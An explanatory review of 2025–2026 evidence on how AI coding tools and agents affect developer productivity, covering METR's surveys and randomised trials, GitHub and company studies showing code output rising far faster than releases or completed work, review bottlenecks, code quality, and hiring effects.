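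Even one survey's results are not always comparable from year to year. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, the annual survey it draws on asked until 2025 whether people used AI tools in their "development process", but in 2026 it asked about using AI tools or agents "in your role at work". The survey also stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession, so the 2026 figure covers people who create code as a primary part of their job. Some of any change between 2025 and 2026 comes from these differences in wording and respondents.

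### How much more people think they achieve

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they produced because of AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value was due to AI.

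The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR expected this gap because Cadillac tasks add more to speed than to value. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Their speed-up for the week is at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times, even if the website had little value.

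*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers use agents, includes 44 accounts of work they did only because the agent existed, though in one of these the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. The case study also notes that self-reported savings leave out the time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. If an engineer saves an hour by sending out a long, unchecked change and a reviewer loses an hour to it, the engineer can honestly report a saving even though the team saved no time overall.

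METR's sample is far from representative. Many respondents came from GitHub, academic directories and METR's own contacts, and more than a third were academics or PhD students. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Interest in AI may well have been a strong reason to respond, though METR also paid about 70% of respondents, $200 each on average.

There are also signs that the highest answers are too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. AI may help less with their work, but they also know better than most people how wrong such estimates have been.

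### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The best-known evidence of that error is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI, and splitting one job into three pull requests didn't count as more work. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded how long they took. METR paid them $150 an hour.

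Tasks took 19% longer on average when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The table applies the trial's percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
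| Measured | 119 minutes (102 to 139) |

The developers could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the times they later recorded, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how AI would change those times. Somebody who has just finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, and has to imagine it. People answering productivity surveys have to do the same.

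Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, where they needed little help and the AI lacked years of unwritten knowledge about the project.

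Inexperience with Cursor, the main tool in the trial, does not seem to explain the slowdown. More than half of the developers had never used it, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A fairer objection to the trial is that its conditions were unusually hard for AI. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

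The trial's 19% figure is very weak evidence of how much current agents help, because most of the AI work in the trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models from well before the November 2025 jump in ability.

The gap between perceived and measured speed is more likely to last, because other studies have found similar gaps. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a review of the evidence by a software team leader, describes a three-week randomised study of Copilot among 106 developers at a large software company. The study found no effect on the number of changes, the number of pull requests or the time taken, yet 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, finds the same pattern across many studies. Positive results are most common where researchers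 asked people for their impressions, while objective measurements are more often neutral or negative.

By a rough calculation, an error as large as the one in the trial would remove most of the gain that people report in METR's survey. Developers in the trial thought AI had cut their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, when the true figure was 1.19, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.49. If people in 2026 misjudged value by the same factor, a reported gain of 2 times would really be about 1.34 times, and a reported gain of 1.4 times would be a slight loss. The size of the error may have changed since the trial, however, and the survey asked different people a different question.

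### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial was meant to track the effect of AI over time, with newer tools and more developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined, supplying more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases.

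| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so random variation could explain either result. The change from 19% slower among the original 16 developers to 18% faster among the ten who returned is more striking, but the two figures don't cover exactly the same people.

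METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because certain developers and tasks are missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. They probably expected the most from it and may also have gained the most. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

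A made-up case shows how this shrinks the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 200 minutes out of 1,000, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only seven tasks and measures a saving of 50 minutes out of 700, or about 7%. The coin flip still assigns the submitted tasks fairly, but the result doesn't account for the tasks that the developer withheld.

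Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents made time hard to record. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something else during the 40 minutes the agent runs. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the developer saved no time counting from start to finish, but saved two-thirds counting only the minutes spent working on it. Someone running several agents at once has to make many such choices about what to count. Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests they wrote, could depend on whether they had AI.

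METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true gain because of the people and tasks missing from the trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The intervals alone don't establish that, so the conclusion depends heavily on what developers told METR and on METR's reasoning about what the trial missed.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the trial missed. TFD found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest savings, which gave an overall saving of about 20%.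 TFD deliberately chose high values, but the method still assumes that the absent developers are no more extreme than the ones METR could observe, and the heaviest users of agents may gain far more than anyone in the sample.

### Other ways to run a trial

METR is considering several new designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody could withhold any, but it would no longer measure people's own work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would prevent people from choosing tasks to suit the randomisation, but even fewer would agree to take part.

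Refusal was less of a problem in earlier trials, when the tools did less. Thomas describes three field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed company, that gave a random group of the 4,867 developers access to Copilot. Those with access completed about 26% more pull requests a week, plus or minus roughly 20 percentage points. The experiments tested Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool. They also measured output by counting pull requests, which developers can split or combine.

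In *(Im)Paired Programming*, published in July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues gave 54 computer science students fixed tasks in building a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their files directly, which resembles ordinary agent use. The comparison group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, which students had to adapt themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

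The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. In a second task, all the students extended their game with help only from the chatbot, and those who had used the agent did little better than the others despite starting from better code. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a similar loss of understanding in a trial with 52 developers, whose comprehension scores fell with AI help unless they used it to get explanations. A trial that measures only how long the task takes would miss this loss, as would a survey taken the same week.

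Short trials can also underestimate agents, because people need time to learn how to use them. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of agent use at a small company that programs industrial robots. This wasn't a controlled trial of ordinary software work. The agent made the engineers more productive only on one highly repetitive task, but their results improved as they gained practice and adapted the agent to their field. Experience with AI mattered more to their success than experience with robots.

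### What it means that developers refuse to work without AI

The refusals that spoiled METR's second trial are themselves evidence. METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, which many would presumably have done anyway. Since the payment also covered hours with AI, anyone who declined gave up about $100 for each hour they would have had to work without AI. Some may have refused because of the trial's paperwork, or because the rate had fallen from $150. METR thinks the lower pay contributed, but that developers refused mainly because they now expected more from AI.

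The median respondent to METR's survey expressed an equally strong preference, saying they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and the salaries were estimates by Claude.

A strong preference for AI doesn't prove that it raises output, though. AI slowed developers down in the first trial, yet many kept using Cursor afterwards, and some said that working with AI took less effort. The students Balepur and colleagues studied preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could describe a wish to save effort as well as time.

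There are still good reasons to give the refusals more weight than developers' impressions from early 2025. Developers then agreed to work without AI on randomly chosen tasks, and the pay cut probably explains only part of the change since. The savings that developers describe have also grown. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Developers can easily misjudge whether a tool saves 20% of their time, but they are much less likely to mistake two hours for 20, even if this participant exaggerated somewhat. The refusals therefore make it likely that AI was saving many of these developers time by early 2026, and probably more than the 4% to 18% that METR measured, but they don't show how much more.

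To measure more accurately how much developers value AI, METR has suggested asking them what payment they would accept to go without it for a month, then taking it away from some of them. It would also like to ask their employers, who have less reason to pay for a tool that only makes the work feel easier.

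## From code written to software shipped

Employers pay for coding agents to get working software, so a natural test of the agents is how much more software gets finished after people adopt them. Two large studies from 2026 suggest that finished software increases much less than code does. Demirer and colleagues estimate that three generations of AI tools together raised developers' commits by about 180% but their releases by only 30%. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton studied 718 companies and found that agents increased lines of code by 30% without a significant rise in completed work.

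### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison because many may have been using AI privately. The pull request matters because people often try new tools when they are busy, and comparing them with less busy developers would make the extra work look like an effect of the tool.

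The researchers repeated the comparison for two products without AI to test whether busy spells still distorted the results. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had little lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a program for packaging software, was associated with a rise of about 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Local agents, which work alongside the developer, raised commits by 109%, so busy spells can't explain most of the increase.

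The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Local agents | Remote agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

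The last column adds effects from different groups of people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Remote agents can't publish releases themselves, so they add nothing to the total of 30%. The figures for local agents, 741% more lines and 20% more releases, are easier to interpret.

Even these percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 40. With local agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Total output therefore grew by less than the averages.

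The release figure also covers only 2,800 of the study's 17,346 Claude Code users, because it leaves out anyone who hadn't published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. If those 2,800 were busier than the rest, their commits probably rose by less than 109%, and the true gap between commits and releases is smaller than it looks. The gap is unlikely to disappear, though, because Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers at different levels of activity, and even a 62% rise in commits is three times the rise in releases.

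Wordy code can't explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases, although it could inflate the number of lines. Developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces either, since the average number of lines per commit didn't fall.

Claude Code's users published 29% more releases, while the estimated increases for users of Codex and Copilot's local agent were close to zero. This gap could reflect differences between the users as much as between the tools. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. That timing suggests better models caused the rise, rather than practice with the tool. Since the data end in March 2026, the averages therefore probably understate what newer agents add.

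### More apps, but no more use

A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four places where people get software. The number of new apps increased in three of them but hardly increased on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

| Store | Earlier number of new apps a month | Number in spring 2026 | Share of new apps with hardly any users, during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
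| Apple's App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Rose from 18% to 31% |

"Hardly any users" means fewer than 10 ratings on the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads on the Chrome Web Store within three months. Agents probably don't account for all of the growth, since the number of new Chrome extensions began to increase in 2024, before most agents existed.

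Total use of each month's new apps, measured over the apps' first three months, didn't rise in any of these three stores. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

They argue that the new apps did not serve even small groups of users better, because a growing share found no audience. That conclusion seems too strong. On the App Store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps still grows if the total number of new apps rises by more than half, and that total had roughly doubled by April 2026. More new apps than before may therefore be finding a modest audience, even though overall use is flat.

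App stores are also a narrow test of coding agents, because they leave out the internal tools and business software that companies build, and a count of new apps misses improvements to existing ones.

### What changed inside companies

Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, could see more of this commercial work because they used Jellyfish's records of engineering work at its client companies. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish reviewed the paper only to check that it didn't disclose confidential information.

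Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in companies that have adopted a tool with changes in companies that haven't adopted it yet. Suppose one company adopts agents in June and another waits until December. If the first company's code output rises by 40% between spring and autumn while the second's rises by 10%, the method attributes the 30-percentage-point difference to agents. This is valid only if both companies' output would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took. That is plausible, although a company that wants to expand quickly might also speed up its approvals.

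| Measure | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone in a company, including people who hardly use the tools.

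Chen and Stratton measured completed work with Jira, a program teams use to record tasks. A task counts as complete once its code is in use. The estimated effect of agents on completed work was small and positive, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. A gain of 5% or 10% is still possible, so "no significant change" doesn't mean that agents had no effect.

Teams might also have started taking on bigger tasks, so that the same number of tasks represented more work. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and the average estimate didn't change. But a count of tasks doesn't measure how valuable they are, or whether the software became more reliable.

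The researchers found a likely cause of the small effect. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, describes a junior engineer whom the researchers interviewed. Only one senior colleague could approve changes to the engineer's project. That colleague looked at them about once a week, so a change can easily wait for days, however fast an agent writes it.

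Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November, with data from 655 companies up to August 2026. After reading the new version, Woodruff (2026) still considers review the main constraint (*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between code and releases with a model in which each stage of production needs both the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, so extra output from one stage is a poor substitute for human effort at the next.

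A simplified version with one stage shows what this implies. Let *q* be the amount of code compared with the amount before AI, and suppose that people do exactly as much reviewing, testing and planning as before. If code and human effort have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

Y = (0.5q^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Before AI, q = 1 and Y = 1. If the amount of code doubles, the first term shrinks to 0.0625 and output rises to 1.21. With unlimited code, the first term disappears, leaving Y = 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so more code alone can raise output by at most 26%.

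The equal weights are only illustrative, and the limit also depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Amount of code | Rise in output, elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 2 times | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| 8 times | 26% | 78% | 183% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 100% | No limit |

The first row is close to what Chen and Stratton observed, a 30% rise in code. For a rise of that size, the model predicts 11% to 14% more output, depending on the elasticity, and their data exclude only a rise above 12%. Their result on completed work is therefore weak evidence of a severe bottleneck, since a modest increase in code would produce only a modest increase in output even without one. The longer reviews are more direct evidence, as are the GitHub figures, which show a far larger increase in code but only slightly more releases.

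Demirer and colleagues' full model has six stages, from lines of code to releases, so the gain shrinks from each stage to the next. They chose the elasticity of 0.25, and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output, to fit the autocomplete results. With those values, unlimited code would raise the number of files by 59%, commits by 32%, pull requests by 20%, projects by 14% and releases by about 9%.

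Local agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. If the model is roughly right, agents must do more than supply code. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same from the middle stages, where agents' effects also exceed the predictions, as they would if agents also helped with commits and pull requests.

The researchers call the model highly stylised. The value of 0.25 deserves some caution because it is based on people using autocomplete in 2022, not on agents, and on the assumption that every stage works the same way.

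### Moving people to the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is not directly comparable to the value of at least 0.5 that Kwa (2026) inferred from the growth of Anthropic's merged code. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, while Kwa estimated it between code and everything else in a researcher's job. The final products also differ, since Demirer and colleagues studied releases by developers on GitHub and Kwa studied research output at one lab.

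The two calculations also treat people's time differently. Demirer and colleagues hold the human effort at later stages fixed, while Kwa assumes that researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. This difference can matter more than the elasticity. Suppose people in the one-stage example spent half their time coding, and agents reduced that time to zero. If they could spend all the saved time on reviewing, testing and planning, they would do twice as much of that work. Output could then reach 2.52 times its old level, instead of 1.26 times, with the same elasticity of 0.25.

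The junior engineer who waits a week for approval can't make that switch, because the engineer's saved time doesn't make up for the reviewer's lack of it. A company could train more reviewers or let more people approve changes, but this takes time. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the results reflect ways of working designed before AI. He recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

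According to Scientific American, a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper indicated that AI can lead open-source developers to spend less time reviewing contributions and more time writing code. That would make a shortage of reviewers worse.

Both studies may therefore have measured companies and projects after they adopted the new tools but before they had reorganised around them. If so, the gains should grow even without better models. Jellyfish also suggests this, but it has a commercial interest in the explanation because it sells software for finding such bottlenecks.

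### Are reviewers too slow, or is the code too poor?

The gap between code written and software finished may exist because agents write good code faster than people can review it, in which case the amount of finished software understates the agents' ability. But if much of the extra code is poor or unwanted, the amount of code overstates that ability.

Some evidence points to a shortage of reviewers. Remote agents increased the number of pull requests by 72%, and a person normally has to review each one before it can be merged. In popular public projects, people also reverted merged changes from most agents about as often as changes from humans. That suggests the code was usually acceptable once it had passed review, though reviewers may have corrected or rejected the worst of it.

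Longer reviews fit either explanation, because both bad code and more code take longer to review. The increase in revisions is harder to explain by a shortage of reviewers alone. Overworked reviewers would probably take longer to start each review or read less carefully, but they wouldn't be expected to ask for more changes. Pipeline Mag reports that the number of changes requested per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed about the same size. The stable size fits Chen and Stratton's main results, since 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests means only about 6% more lines in each.

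Pipeline Mag mentions another possible cause: some companies tightened their approval rules after outages. Reviewers may also be more suspicious of code they know an agent wrote. In either case, they could request more changes even if the code was no worse.

Poor code and slow review can also reinforce each other. Suppose a team submits 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 22. With agents, the team submits 25, so it merges 22 and the backlog grows by three each week. If each review also takes 10% longer because the code needs more corrections, the reviewers have time for only 20, and the team merges no more than it did before it had agents.

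The best separate evidence on code quality comes from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), which compares public projects before and after their first pull request from an agent. It matches 401 projects that had shown no earlier sign of AI editing tools with 606 similar projects. Another 167 projects already used such tools, and these have 92 matches. Most of the projects that adopted agents did so between April and June 2025.

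| Change after agents arrived | Agents were the first visible AI tool | Project already used AI editing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +4% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | +1% (not significant) |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +17% (not significant) |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +35% |

In the projects that already used AI tools, activity rose briefly and then fell. After six months, commits were an estimated 24% lower than expected and added lines 45% lower. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already gained most of what AI could offer and were held back by coordination and review. The projects were also more popular and busier, so they may have had stricter standards for merging.

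The complexity score measures how hard the code is to follow, for instance because of many nested conditions. It rose by about a third in both groups, even after adjustment for project size. More complex code usually takes longer to review and change, so working faster now could slow a project down later. But neither complexity nor a warning is a fault in itself. In the projects with earlier AI tools, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. These results also describe the models of 2025.

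Some of the new code also appears to be unwanted. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have received more low-quality AI-made submissions, which take up their main developers' time. Many of the new apps in app stores have almost no users. Neither fact is strong evidence about code that a company asked for. Jellyfish points out that engineers may spend the time they save on useful work that adds no new features, such as writing extra tests or tidying old code.

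On balance, poor first drafts seem to have caused much of the delay, at least with the agents of 2025, and a shortage of reviewers made it worse. The two problems are partly linked. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the amount of review each piece of AI work needs is a measure of how good the AI is, and the bottleneck at a stage disappears if its output needs no review. A reliable agent would need less checking, though companies might keep some review for accountability.

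### Jobs and hiring

Companies could also use agents to produce the same software with fewer people, so completed work might stay flat even though each engineer achieved more. Chen and Stratton found no detectable job losses after companies adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. A company that completed as much work as before with 10% fewer engineers would have raised output per engineer by 11%, and they can't rule out an average effect of that size.

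An effect may appear in hiring before it appears in headcount. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,425 large customers of GitHub Enterprise, a version of GitHub for big organisations. Companies that adopted Copilot were already adding software engineers faster than those that didn't, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. The study instead used the dates on which companies' existing GitHub contracts came up for review. GitHub and its customers had set these dates before Copilot's business version launched in January 2023, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. Companies with early review dates therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner for a reason unrelated to their hiring plans.

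Among companies that adopted Copilot because of this timing, hiring for technical jobs was about 36% lower a year later (confidence interval 3% to 65%), and hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45% (1% to 85%). Both intervals are wide. There was no detectable change in how many people left or in the total number of technical staff. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts didn't change either, so a general cutback at these companies is an unlikely explanation.

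The data end in June 2025, so they mostly reflect autocomplete and chatbots, not agents. Dillon works at Microsoft, which has an interest in Copilot's success. A fall in hiring also doesn't prove the tools replaced anyone's work, because managers may have hired fewer people while expecting gains that hadn't yet arrived.
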